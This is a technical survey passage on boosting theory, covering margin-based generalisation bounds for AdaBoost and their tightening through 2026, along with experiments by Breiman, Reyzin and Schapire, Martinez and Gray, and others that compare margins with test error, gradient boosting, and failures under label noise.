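Taking shorter steps is a much smaller change to AdaBoost, and it is enough to get close to ρ. Suppose we cap the total vote at B and minimise the exponential loss. A vote with minimum margin ρ can achieve a loss of at most e^(−Bρ), while a vote with minimum margin m has a loss of at least e^(−Bm)/n from its worst example alone. The minimiser therefore has a minimum margin of at least ρ − ln(n)/B, which approaches ρ as the cap grows. Shorter steps follow the path of these capped minimisers more closely than AdaBoost's full-sized steps, which can overshoot it.

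Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, turned this idea into a guarantee. Let each vote be ν times the classifier's edge, where ν is a constant between 0 and 1. For small edges, the edge itself is close to AdaBoost's usual vote: an edge of 0.4 would normally earn a vote of 0.42. Once T is large enough for all margins to be non-negative, the minimum margin after T rounds is at least

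(1 − ν/2)ρ − ln(n)/(Tνρ)

As the number of rounds grows, the guaranteed margin tends to ρ/2 with ν = 1 and to 0.95ρ with ν = 0.1, but the smaller step takes longer to approach its limit. For ρ = 0.4 and n = 10,000, the guaranteed margin after 1,000 rounds is 0.18 with ν = 1 and 0.15 with ν = 0.1. After 10,000 rounds, it is 0.20 and 0.36 respectively. Setting ν = v/ρ brings the minimum margin within v of ρ after 2 ln(n)/v² rounds, the same rate as algorithms designed to maximise margins. For votes equal to ν times AdaBoost's, Telgarsky proves only a result in the limit of infinitely many rounds. Friedman had already proposed multiplying the votes by a small constant, which he called shrinkage. This is common in gradient boosting, the family of methods that extends AdaBoost to other losses.

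### The fewest voters for a given margin

In 2013 Nie and colleagues conjectured that any method needs on the order of ln(n)/v² base classifiers, except when v is so small that about n classifiers are enough. Grønlund and colleagues refuted this with SparsiBoost, an algorithm that needs only O(ln(nv²)/v²). It first runs AdaBoostV to get a larger vote with a minimum margin within v/2 of ρ. Then it repeatedly halves the number of voters and adjusts the remaining weights, so that no training example's margin moves by more than v/2 in total. With n = 10,000 and v = 0.02, the logarithm drops from 9.2 to 1.4, which would make the vote about 85% smaller if the constants were equal. Training is no faster, because AdaBoostV still has to produce all the original voters.

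They also proved a matching lower bound. For some training sets and base classes, every vote of T base classifiers falls short of ρ by at least a constant times √(ln(n/T)/T), no matter which algorithm chose it. The bound applies for T up to a constant fraction of n. With n + 1 base classifiers, it is always possible to reach ρ exactly.

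## How tight the margin bounds are, and AdaBoost's exact rate

Theorists tightened the 1998 bound in several steps, found its best possible form for finite base classes in 2025, and used a related bound to determine AdaBoost's worst-case error in 2026.

Two quantities are enough to compare the bounds: the fraction p of training examples with margin at most θ, and K = ln|H|/(θ²n), or d/(θ²n) for an infinite class of VC-dimension d. Without constants and the small terms in δ, the 1998 bound is p + √(K ln n). In the earlier example with n = 10,000, θ = 0.5 and ln|H| = 50, K is 0.02 and √(K ln n) is 0.43.

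### Sharper upper bounds

Breiman's 1999 bound covers votes whose training margins all exceed θ, so that p = 0. Its complexity term is K ln n, without the square root, which is 0.18 in the example. The bound improves because a sample with no errors leaves less uncertainty about the true error rate. If 10,000 examples contain no errors, a true error rate of 0.1% is very unlikely, because the probability of seeing no errors at that rate is below e^−10. If half of the examples are errors, the true rate could plausibly be almost a percentage point above 50%. The 1998 proof used Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the wider uncertainty in every case.

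The constants are still large. *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) restates Breiman's theorem in full, and with the theorem's constants the bound in the example is 7.4. It drops below 1 only with slightly more than 100,000 training examples. A single training example with a margin of 0.1 would also force θ below 0.1 and raise K ln n from 0.18 to at least 4.6.

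Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, removed the logarithm and kept the square root. They measured the richness of a class by its Rademacher complexity, its ability to fit pure noise. Suppose each of the n inputs gets a random label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each function in the class then has an average, over the n inputs, of its value times the random label. The Rademacher complexity is the largest absolute value among these averages, itself averaged over all random labellings and training sets. For a finite class of base classifiers, it is at most about √(2 ln|H|/n), which is 0.1 in the example.

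Voting does not increase this number. A vote's match with the random labels is the weighted average of its members' matches, so no vote fits the noise better than the best base classifier. The proof replaces the count of errors with a ramp function of the margin, which equals 1 for margins of 0 or less, falls linearly to 0 at θ, and stays at 0 beyond that. Because the ramp's steepness is at most 1/θ, it can multiply the complexity of the class by at most 1/θ. Up to constants, the bound is therefore p + √K, and √K is 0.14 in the example. With the constants of the original proof, the term is 0.8, which is larger than the 0.60 of the 1998 proof but shrinks faster as n grows.

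In 2011 Liwei Wang and colleagues published a bound that adapts to the observed error rate. For each fraction p, they took the largest θ with at most that fraction of the training margins at or below θ. They then calculated the highest true error rate statistically compatible with p, allowing more for sampling error when θ is small. The equilibrium margin is the θ that makes the bound smallest. With all constants and a 1% chance of failure, the bound at p = 0 in the example is 0.92. The bound has no simple formula, so it is hard to compare with the others.

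Gao and Zhou's own bound does have one. Up to constants it is

p + √(pK ln n) + K ln n

At p = 0 this is Breiman's bound, and when p is large it has the same form as the 1998 bound. The proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one that uses the variance, because the observed frequency of a rare event fluctuates less than that of a common one. For the earlier example of a vote that misclassifies 1% of the training set and has margins above 0.5 on the rest, the 1998 bound was 0.44 and Gao and Zhou's is 0.24.

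Breiman had reasoned that the minimum margin must matter more than the whole margin distribution because the bound based on the minimum margin was sharper. Gao and Zhou's bound uses the whole distribution and is sharper than Breiman's, which removed one of his arguments against the margin explanation. They called this a complete answer to Breiman's doubt, but a sharper upper bound cannot explain why larger margins came with higher test error in some experiments.

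Gao and Zhou also proved a bound that includes the average margin and a measure of how spread out the margins are. The average alone is not enough, as they show with three voting classifiers that have the same average margin but generalisation errors of 1/2, 1/3 and 0.

### What a lower bound adds

An upper bound on error can be much larger than necessary because its proof is loose. A lower bound limits how much a better proof could improve it. For margins, a lower bound consists of a data source, a base class and a vote that has the stated margins and an error at least as large as the bound. No theorem that covers every data source and every vote can then guarantee a smaller error.

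Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019) gave the first such lower bounds in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*. One of their data sources has a single very common input and about ln|H|/θ² rare ones, each with probability 1/(10n). Coin tosses determine the labels. The training set misses most of the rare inputs, and a learning algorithm can only guess the labels of the missing ones. Every algorithm therefore has an error of order K on some such source, even though some vote has margins of at least θ on the training examples. The number of rare inputs cannot be much larger, because a class of size |H| must be able to form such a vote for every outcome of the coin tosses.

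They also proved that some votes with these margins have an error of order K ln n. This matched the last term of Gao and Zhou's bound, so only the middle term remained in doubt.

Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, narrowed that gap with a vote that is wrong on inputs that appear too rarely in the training set. If the source draws uniformly from 100 inputs and n = 10,000, each input should appear about 100 times, but the least frequent will typically appear only about 75 times. A vote that is wrong on that input alone has a training error of 0.75% and a generalisation error of 1%. When the vote errs on a smaller share of the inputs, their shortfall in the training set can be relatively larger, which adds a factor of √ln(1/p) to the middle term. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen conjectured that the resulting formula was the correct one.

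### The tight bound for finite classes

Kasper Green Larsen and Natascha Schalburg proved the matching upper bound in November 2025, in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*. For every θ at which K is below 1/e, and up to a constant factor on the last two terms and small terms in δ, the generalisation error is at most

p + √(pK ln(e/p)) + K ln(1/K)

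When every margin is above θ, only the last term remains, which in the example is 0.02 × ln 50, or about 0.08. The table sets all constants to 1 and also gives the total for the vote with 1% of its margins at or below 0.5.

| Year of bound | Formula | All margins above 0.5 | 1% at or below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | p + √(K ln n) | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 1999 | K ln n, for p = 0 | 0.18 | does not apply |
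| 2002 | p + √K | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 2013 | p + √(pK ln n) + K ln n | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 2025 | p + √(pK ln(e/p)) + K ln(1/K) | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The 2002 bound is smaller than the 2013 bound here because the sample is small. With all margins above 0.5, the 2013 bound becomes the smaller one at about 20,000 examples.

Like the 1998 proof, the new one replaces the full vote f with an average g of N randomly drawn base classifiers. The old proof needed N to be of order ln(n)/θ² because it dropped two negative terms. Larsen and Schalburg kept them, so each probability that f and g differ on new examples is offset by a similar probability on training examples, and vice versa.

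The chance that g has a margin above θ/2 depends only on the margin of f. Each chance and its offset are therefore averages of the same function of that margin, one over the data source and the other over the training set. Larsen and Schalburg smooth the function's jumps with a ramp, then use Rademacher complexity to show that the two averages nearly cancel. Their difference is smaller than the original chance by a factor of about √K. An N of order ln(e/p)/θ² is now enough, and the ln n under the root becomes ln(e/p).

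The theorem matches the lower bound up to constants, except when n is enormous compared with |H|, but its proof does not work for infinite classes. When p = 0, Gao and Zhou's bound for infinite classes has a term of K ln(n) ln(n/d). With d = 10, n = 10,000 and θ = 0.5, K is 0.004 and this term is 0.25. Høgsgaard and Larsen reduced the term in 2025 to K ln(1/K) (ln ln(1/K))², or 0.06. The 2026 paper on AdaBoost removed the (ln ln(1/K))² factor, which leaves K ln(1/K), or 0.02. For infinite classes and p above 0, the best form of the middle term is still unknown.

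### AdaBoost's rate

After ln(n)/γ² rounds, every training margin of AdaBoost exceeds γ/2, so a bound for p = 0 applies with θ = γ/2. Mikael Møller Høgsgaard proved in July 2026, in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, that the generalisation error is then at most a constant times

d ln(nγ²/d)/(nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10, γ = 0.2 and n = 10,000, the first part is 0.092 and the second, at δ = 0.01, is 0.0005. A lower bound from 2023 has the same form, so apart from the constant nobody can improve the guarantee.

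The proof uses a ghost sample, a second set of examples that exists only in the argument. Suppose some vote has margins above θ on all n training examples but errs with probability at least ε. If we draw m = εn/2 ghost examples from the same distribution, the vote gets all of them wrong with probability at least ε^m. The probability that such a vote exists is therefore at most ε^−m times the probability that some vote has margins above θ on the whole training set and at most 0 on the whole ghost sample.

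To bound the chance of the stranger event, we pool the n + m examples and pick at random which m of them are the ghosts. This doesn't change the probability, because all the examples come from the same distribution. The event happens only if some vote separates the chosen ghosts from the rest with a gap of θ. If votes could separate k of the examples in every possible way with this gap, the best vote's correlation with random labels on those k examples would average at least θ/2. The Rademacher complexity of the base class on k examples is only of order √(d/k), so k can be at most some D of order d/θ². A standard counting lemma then limits the number of separable choices to (e(n+m)/D)^D.

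There are at least ((n+m)/m)^m ways to choose the ghosts, and m is at most half of ε(n+m), so dividing by ε^m leaves a total probability of at most (e(n+m)/D)^D × 2^−m. This is below δ once m exceeds a multiple of D ln(n/D) + ln(1/δ). Since m = εn/2, solving for ε gives the formula above.

The standard argument uses a ghost sample as large as the training set. This proof uses one small enough that we can require an error on every ghost example, which creates the gap of θ needed for the Rademacher step. Høgsgaard writes that the idea came out of interactions with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and credits the model with a significant contribution.

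Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert (2023) proved the matching lower bound in *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner*. Their argument starts from the fact that random draws miss some inputs. If 10,000 draws come uniformly from 2,000 inputs, each input appears five times on average, but about 13 inputs, or 0.67% of the source, never appear. That is five times the share that 13 draws make up of the sample. The logarithm in AdaBoost's rate comes from this effect.

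AdaBoost gives every training example a positive weight in every round, so any input with zero weight is missing from the training set. Høgsgaard and colleagues use this to construct a weak learner whose classifiers always have advantage γ on the weighted training data but are wrong more often than right on a fixed set of missing inputs. The final vote then errs on a constant fraction of about d/γ² inputs. The same construction works against other algorithms that run the weak learner on the full training set, including AdaBoostV, which is designed to maximise the minimum margin but still can't avoid the logarithmic factor.

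### Learners with a better guarantee

*Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (Larsen and Ritzert, 2022) proved that the best possible guarantee for any method that uses such a weak learner is of order d/(γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n. In the example the first term is 0.025, compared with 0.092 for AdaBoost. Their algorithm reaches this rate by running a version of AdaBoost on about n^0.79 overlapping subsets of the training data, or nearly 1,500 runs for 10,000 examples, and taking a majority vote of the results.

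Optimal boosting is also possible with much less computation. Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that Breiman's bagging makes the best possible use of noise-free data with only a logarithmic number of resamples. Running AdaBoost on each resample gives an optimal booster with about ln(n/δ) runs, or 14 in the example if the constant is 1. Høgsgaard and Larsen later used their sharpened margin bound to prove that a majority vote of three AdaBoost classifiers, each trained on its own independent sample, has the optimal average error.

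Running AdaBoost on random subsets of the training data helps because the weak learner cannot determine whether an input with zero weight is missing from the whole training set or only from the current subset. An adversarial weak learner can therefore no longer concentrate its errors on the inputs that appear in no run.

Margins therefore explain AdaBoost's guarantee, but AdaBoost is not an optimal learner. The optimal methods take a majority vote of majority votes, which is not a weighted vote of base classifiers, so the voting margin does not directly apply to the final classifier. *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2024) argues that the number of examples needed is not the only measure that matters, and recommends comparing the optimal learners in experiments.

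### Worst cases and ordinary data

The lower bounds use data sources and weak learners that theorists built to be as bad as possible. Programs that grow decision trees are not designed to be wrong on inputs missing from the training sample. The lower bounds also apply only to small margins. Those of 2019 and 2020 cover only θ below 1/40, so they do not show that the 0.08 in the example is unavoidable.

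On the letter data, even the tight formula is far from AdaBoost's test error of 3.1%. With ln|H| at least 2,800 and n = 16,000, K is at least 0.175 for every θ. For all the thresholds that the 2025 theorem covers, K ln(1/K) is therefore at least 0.3 before multiplying by the theorem's constant. This is about ten times the test error. The formula is for two classes and the letter problem has 26, but that difference is unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

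The bounds must also hold for every possible vote over H, but AdaBoost builds only some of them. Koltchinskii, Panchenko and Fernando Lozano ran AdaBoost with simple base classifiers and compared its error with a family of bounds calculated from the training margins. The bounds held with their unknown constant set to 1, and for AdaBoost they held even at settings sharper than the theory allows. Koltchinskii and Panchenko suggested that AdaBoost's votes may come from a much less complex subset of all votes.

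The 2020 lower bound is also limited to base classifiers that always output +1 or −1. Modern gradient boosting programs use trees whose outputs are close to 0 on most examples, and Grønlund and colleagues found that such programs can match or beat AdaBoost with much smaller margins.

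## Boosting experiments that set margins against test error

A margin bound is an upper limit on the error, so only experiments can show whether larger margins lower the error in practice. Breiman ran the first experiment whose results went clearly against the margin explanation.

### Breiman's test

If large margins make AdaBoost accurate, an algorithm that gets larger margins from similar base classifiers should be even more accurate. Breiman tested this in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999) with arc-gv, his variant of AdaBoost that pushes the minimum margin towards its largest possible value. He ran both algorithms for 100 rounds with CART decision trees as base classifiers, pruning every tree to the same number of leaves to keep them equally complex.

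With 16-leaf trees, arc-gv's margins were higher than AdaBoost's across the whole distribution. The 1998 bound was therefore at least as low for arc-gv at every threshold θ, but arc-gv had the higher test error in almost every case.

Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete. He also pointed out that the bounds exceed 1 in all practical cases, so many other factors could also affect the error. He suspected that overfitting begins "if we try too hard to make the margins larger". Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *On Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, quote that remark and report the same pattern in some neural networks.

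### Equal leaves, unequal trees

Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment in 2006 on five two-class problems: breast cancer, radar signals from the ionosphere, DNA splice sites, and two pairs of handwritten digits, 1 against 7 and 4 against 9. They kept the 16-leaf trees and averaged over ten random splits of the data. After 100 rounds, arc-gv's margins were not yet much higher than AdaBoost's, so they ran both algorithms for 500 rounds. Each cell below gives arc-gv's result first and AdaBoost's second.

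| Data set | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Average tree depth | Test minus training error of a single tree (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.04 / 2.46 | 0.64 / 0.61 | 9.71 / 7.86 | 4.1 / 3.5 |
| Ionosphere | 7.69 / 3.46 | 0.97 / 0.77 | 8.89 / 7.23 | 9.9 / 8.9 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.76 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 7.47 / 7.41 | 2.0 / 1.9 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.38 / 2.04 | 0.53 / 0.49 | 7.39 / 6.70 | 4.1 / 3.7 |
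| Splice | 3.45 / 3.18 | 0.46 / 0.42 | 7.12 / 6.67 | 4.7 / 4.3 |

Breiman's finding held up on all five problems, with arc-gv producing larger minimum margins but more test errors than AdaBoost. Some of the differences in error are small. On the breast cancer data, with 69 patients in each test set, arc-gv made 21 mistakes in 690 predictions and AdaBoost made 17. The ionosphere test sets had only 36 examples each, and the algorithms differed by about one and a half mistakes per split. The strongest evidence comes from distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, where arc-gv made 88 mistakes on 5,000 test images and AdaBoost made 48.

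Reyzin and Schapire's explanation, based on the last two columns, is that arc-gv got its larger margins with more complex trees. This matters because the margin bound depends on the complexity of the base classifiers as well as on the margins. Trees with the same number of leaves can differ in depth. A 16-leaf tree can have as few as four questions on every path, or as many as fifteen on its longest. Arc-gv's trees were deeper, and a leaf at the end of a long chain of questions tends to describe a narrow group of training examples. The trees' accuracy also fell more from training to test data.

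This removes the direct contradiction, because the two algorithms used trees of different complexity. It is less clear whether the extra complexity is large enough to explain the extra errors. On the digits 1 and 7, the trees differ by only 0.06 in average depth and the single-tree gaps by 0.1 points, yet arc-gv made nearly twice as many mistakes as AdaBoost.

A rough count also suggests that the extra depth of arc-gv's trees raises the bound only slightly. The digit images have 196 pixels with four intensity levels each, so a split can use any of 588 different tests. A 16-leaf tree has 15 splits and 16 leaf labels, and it has one of 9,694,845 shapes. That makes ln|H| about 123, including 16 from the choice of shape. Even if all of AdaBoost's trees had the same shape, its ln|H| would be 107, which is 13% lower. Arc-gv's minimum margins on the two digit problems are about 8% larger, which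 reduces ln|H|/θ² by 14%. By this count, the bound at the minimum margin is still slightly lower for arc-gv. A finer measure of tree complexity might reverse that, but tree shapes alone do not.

By definition, a vote's average training margin equals 1 minus twice the average training error of its members, weighted by their votes. On the digits 1 and 7, the average tree had a training error of 0.6% with arc-gv and 3.7% with AdaBoost, so the average margins must have been close to 0.99 and 0.93. Arc-gv's larger average margin is therefore not a separate finding from its trees' closer fit to the training data.

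The same identity holds on the test images, where the average tree erred 2.6% of the time with arc-gv and 5.6% with AdaBoost. Arc-gv's average margin was therefore probably higher on those images too, but its combined vote was wrong more often. That can only happen if arc-gv's trees tend to make their mistakes on the same images, where a vote cannot correct them. Reyzin and Schapire call the lower single-tree errors curious, and note that good individual trees do not guarantee a good combination.

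### Decision stumps

Decision stumps each have a single split, so all have the same complexity by almost any measure. Reyzin and Schapire ran both algorithms on stumps for 100 rounds and averaged the results over 100 trials. Each cell again gives the arc-gv result first.

| Data set | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.15 / 4.29 | −0.01 / −0.06 | 0.07 / 0.27 |
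| Ionosphere | 10.27 / 9.58 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.09 / 0.20 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.12 / 1.10 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.14 / 0.36 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.38 / 6.28 | −0.02 / −0.07 | 0.05 / 0.20 |
| Splice | 7.22 / 6.79 | −0.01 / −0.07 | 0.06 / 0.21 |

Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five problems. AdaBoost's was slightly larger on the other two, but that difference disappears with more rounds. AdaBoost's average margins were two to four times as large as Arc-gv's on all five problems, and its test error was lower on four. Because the bound depends on the whole distribution of margins, these results agree with the margin explanation and show that the minimum margin is a poor predictor of test error.

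The agreement between average margin and test error is weak, however. On the digits 1 and 7, AdaBoost's average margin was 2.6 times arc-gv's, but their test errors differed by only one image in 5,000. On breast cancer, the vote with the smaller average margin had slightly lower test error.

The experiments with stumps also could not test Breiman's objection, because it concerned a vote with higher margins than AdaBoost's throughout the distribution, and arc-gv did not produce one from stumps. Reyzin and Schapire tried other base classifiers of constant complexity, and AdaBoost had higher average margins than arc-gv every time. They left open whether arc-gv can ever produce higher margins throughout the distribution without using more complex classifiers.

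### Keeping the classifiers and changing the votes

We can also control complexity by running AdaBoost once, keeping its base classifiers, and recomputing only their voting weights. Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans did this in 1998 with a linear program that maximises the minimum margin. The new weights gave larger minimum margins than AdaBoost's but more often than not did worse on test data. Grove and Schuurmans also ran AdaBoost for far longer than usual and found that it eventually overfits on some problems.

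In *Direct Optimization of Margins Improves Generalization in Combined Classifiers*, Mason, Bartlett and Baxter optimised the margin distribution instead. Their algorithm, DOOM, adjusts the voting weights to minimise a loss that falls steeply as an example's margin rises from 0 to θ and only gently outside that range. Raising a strongly negative margin reduces the loss little until the margin reaches 0, so DOOM can leave such examples misclassified and enlarge the margins of the others. The loss resembles the first term of the margin bound, and θ has the same role in both.

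The DOOM experiments used stumps from AdaBoost on ten public data sets, with θ chosen by the error on held-out data. DOOM had a lower test error than AdaBoost on all but one data set. On the sonar data, DOOM misclassified more than 20% of the training examples, while AdaBoost misclassified none, yet DOOM's test error was five percentage points lower. Some of DOOM's best combined classifiers had much smaller minimum margins than AdaBoost's.

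These results are the best early evidence that optimising margins can help. But Mason and colleagues shortened some of the training sets to make overfitting more likely. They also used the held-out data to choose among many values of θ, with 1,000 random starting points for each, while AdaBoost used it only to decide when to stop. Part of DOOM's advantage may come from this wider search. Later algorithms that optimise margins directly have also beaten AdaBoost on benchmarks. *Direct 0-1 Loss Minimization and Margin Maximization with Boosting* (2013), for example, presents an algorithm that first reduces the number of training errors and then enlarges a margin of the user's choice.

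None of these algorithms guarantees that every margin rises. Martinez and Gray (2019), in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*, wrote a linear program that does. It keeps AdaBoost's trees and finds new voting weights that raise each training margin by at least ξ, with ξ as large as possible. The new vote therefore scores at least as well as the old one on any summary of the margins. This comes close to the test that Reyzin and Schapire had asked for.

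With 750 four-leaf trees on the ionosphere data, every margin rose by at least 0.033, and test error fell from 6.6% to 5.7%. With 500 trees of 16 leaves on data about credit applications, every margin rose by at least 0.030, but test error rose from 11.1% to 14.4%. On the credit data, the equilibrium margin θ, from the 2011 bound of Liwei Wang and colleagues, rose from 0.236 to 0.283. This made the term 1/θ² about 30% smaller, so the bound fell even though test error rose.

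Martinez and Gray extended the comparison to 20 data sets. With stumps, the program could seldom improve on AdaBoost's margins. With four-leaf trees it usually could, and they compared the votes after 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 rounds. The new votes did better in 12 of these 80 comparisons, AdaBoost's in 10, and the rest were ties.

The individual results are noisy. Mistakes fell from seven to six on the 106 ionosphere test examples and rose from 23 to 30 on the 208 credit examples. The program also gave zero weight to 660 of the 750 trees in the ionosphere example, and averaging over fewer trees may have reduced accuracy somewhat. Even so, higher margins with the same trees produced no consistent gain. Any benefit from raising every margin by about 0.03 is too small to distinguish from chance on these problems.

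### Gradient boosting with tiny margins

Breiman and his critics compared two versions of AdaBoost, but most people now use gradient boosting in practice. In 2020 Grønlund and colleagues compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a gradient boosting program, on four data sets. They gave both programs trees with the same number of leaves and ran each for 200 rounds. They used equal numbers of training and test examples from each data set. Forest Cover, where the task is to predict the type of tree cover on a piece of land, had about 250,000 of each.

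| Data set | Program | Test error (%) | Mean margin | Spread M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover | AdaBoost | 3.31 | 0.170 | 0.969 |
| | LightGBM | 2.91 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| Boone | AdaBoost | 5.89 | 0.311 | 0.917 |
| | LightGBM | 5.52 | 0.082 | 0.056 |
| Higgs | AdaBoost | 27.7 | 0.075 | 0.990 |
| | LightGBM | 25.1 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| Diabetes | AdaBoost | 26.8 | 0.148 | 0.973 |
| | LightGBM | 26.0 | 0.142 | 0.214 |

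The last column is for their refined bound. On Forest Cover, LightGBM's mean margin was a sixth of AdaBoost's, yet its test error was 0.40 points lower, more than ten times the standard deviation between AdaBoost's runs. Arc-gv's poor results had been attributed to its deeper trees, but LightGBM did better than AdaBoost here even though its trees were also slightly deeper.

The size of LightGBM's margins depends partly on how we measure them. Each leaf of a LightGBM tree returns a number of any size, rather than a vote of +1 or −1. To compute voting margins, we divide each tree's outputs by their largest absolute value, so that they all lie between −1 and 1. We then multiply the tree's weight in the vote by the same number, which leaves the predictions unchanged. A LightGBM tree typically has a large output for a handful of training examples and tiny outputs for the rest. On Forest Cover,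 only about one output in 5,000 was larger than 0.95 in absolute value after this rescaling.

Suppose the first tree has a vote of 1 and outputs 1 for an example whose label is +1, so the margin is 1. If the later trees also have votes of 1 but output 0 for this example, then after t rounds the score is still 1 but the total vote is t, so the margin has fallen to 1/t. After 200 rounds it is 0.005. The prediction for this example has not changed, but the 1/θ² in the margin bound has grown by a factor of 40,000.

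To avoid this penalty, Grønlund and colleagues returned to the sampling proof, which replaces the full vote with an average of N randomly drawn base classifiers. The number of draws needed for a given example depends on how far the individual outputs scatter around the full vote. If every output is +1 or −1, the average squared distance from the full vote is 1 minus the squared margin, which is close to 1 when margins are small. If nearly all outputs are close to 0, the squared distance is tiny and a few draws are enough.

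They summarise these squared distances over the training set in a number M, which gives extra weight to the examples with the widest scatter. Their bound has the form of Gao and Zhou's, except that 1/θ² becomes the larger of M/θ² and 1/θ. M is at most 4, so up to constants the new bound is never worse, and it can be much smaller. For example, if 100 voters have equal weight, and on each training example one outputs the correct label and the other 99 output 0, then every margin is 0.01 and the old factor is 10,000. M is below 0.01, so the new factor is 100.

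The change removes most of the discrepancy. With θ set to the mean margin on Forest Cover, the old factor is 35 for AdaBoost and about 1,280 for LightGBM, while the new one is 34 for AdaBoost and 36 for LightGBM. Grønlund and colleagues plotted the new factor across the margin distribution and report that it ranks the two programs in the same order as their test errors, with LightGBM slightly ahead. They report the same result on the other data sets. At the mean margins, however, the factor is clearly lower for LightGBM on Higgs (89 against 177) and Diabetes (11 against 44) but a little higher on Forest Cover and Boone.

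So the refined bound no longer ranks LightGBM far behind AdaBoost, but because its constants are unspecified, it can hardly show which of two nearly equal classifiers is better. Grønlund and colleagues say the match does not prove that small outputs are the real or only explanation.

They repeated the comparison with stumps, and LightGBM had the lower test error on all four data sets. On Forest Cover and Higgs, however, training and test error differed by only about 0.1 points for both programs. LightGBM did better on those two because it fit the training data better, not because it overfit less, and margins are not meant to explain that kind of difference.

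### The statistical view

Some researchers explain AdaBoost without margins. In 2000 Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani described it as a way to fit a statistical model. If inputs of a certain kind have the label +1 with probability P, and the vote gives them the score F, their expected exponential loss is Pe^−F + (1−P)e^F. This is smallest at F = ½ ln(P/(1−P)), which is 1.10 for P = 0.9 and 0 for P = 0.5. An algorithm that minimises the exponential loss therefore estimates the odds of each label, and the sign of the score gives the more likely one.

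On this view AdaBoost resembles logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, and users should take the usual precautions of choosing small trees that match the structure of the problem, shrinking the votes and stopping before the model overfits. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani also proposed LogitBoost, which replaces the exponential loss with the logistic loss. The logistic loss grows more slowly for examples with very negative scores.

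The statistical view explains what AdaBoost would do with unlimited data, but it does less to explain why classification of new data often keeps improving after the vote gets the whole training set right. From that point, the loss can approach zero only if the scores grow without limit, so the implied probabilities get worse with every round, approaching 0 and 1 even for inputs whose labels are uncertain.

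Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, tested the practical advice on simulated data, for which the true probabilities are known. In some cases the advice failed. Larger trees could beat stumps even when a sum of single-feature rules was the right model, and stopping early could make results worse. The journal printed replies with the paper, including Bickel and Ritov's (2008) *Response to Mease and Wyner*, subtitled "And Yet It Overfits".

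Margins fit the late rounds better, because they can keep growing after the training error reaches zero. But they have no special connection with the exponential loss, and the results of many of the simulations depend on tree size, which enters the margin bound only through the complexity of H.

### Fitting the noise without spreading it

Wyner, Matthew Olson, Justin Bleich and Mease offered a different account in 2017. They compared AdaBoost with random forests, a version of bagging that grows large trees and considers only a random subset of features at each split. Random forests neither minimise a loss over rounds nor reweight examples, but they are often about as accurate as AdaBoost. Both methods can fit the training data perfectly, including any wrong labels. Wyner and his co-authors conjectured that both succeed because averaging many large trees confines the effect of a wrong label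 to a very small region around the mislabelled example.

A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example fits the training data perfectly. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, the rule misclassifies about 10% of new inputs because their nearest neighbour has a bad label. If a vote of large trees confines the effect of each bad label to a tenth of the region closest to that example, the error falls to about 1%. Further rounds then help by smoothing the vote elsewhere. Wyner and his co-authors therefore recommended large trees, no early stopping and no other restraint, the opposite of the statistical advice.

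The interpolation account explains why a perfect fit need not be harmful, and why the letter experiment worked with trees of 2,000 nodes. It is harder to test than the margin explanation because it gives no quantity that we can compute from the training data and compare with the test error. The two accounts are compatible, since a vote that fits every training example has only positive margins, and the interpolation account does not predict which of the many such votes will do best.

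### Wrong labels

AdaBoost fails most often when labels are noisy. It can keep increasing the weight on a mislabelled example until the weak learner is mainly fitting that example. In 2000, Thomas Dietterich compared ensembles of decision trees and found that boosting was the most accurate method when there was little noise, but bagging was much better when many labels were wrong.

Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed in 2010 how bad this can get. Their construction has four equally common examples, all with the true label +1, and two base classifiers whose outputs lie between −1 and 1:

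| | Output of h₁ | Output of h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Example 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Examples 3 and 4 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

On its own, h₁ classifies all four examples correctly, and without noise boosting finds a vote that does the same. If 10% of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong and there are many copies of each example, the exponential loss is smallest when h₁ has a voting weight of about 1.27 and h₂ about 2.01. The score on examples 3 and 4 is then 0.05 × (1.27 − 2.01), or −0.04, so the vote gets half of the data wrong.

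The mislabelled copies of example 1 each add e^α₁ to the loss, which stops α₁ from growing much beyond 1.10. With α₁ that small, h₁ gives the other examples scores near 0.06. Adding weight to h₂ raises the score of example 2 five times as fast as it lowers the scores of examples 3 and 4, so the total loss keeps falling even after those two are misclassified.

Long and Servedio proved that for each booster in a broad family, and for any noise rate above zero, there is a simple data set on which the booster fails in this way. The data set depends on the booster's loss. The family covers boosters that reduce a convex loss, one whose slope never decreases as the score rises, and it includes AdaBoost and LogitBoost. The statistical view's main remedies, stopping early and limiting the total vote, do not prevent the failure on these data sets.

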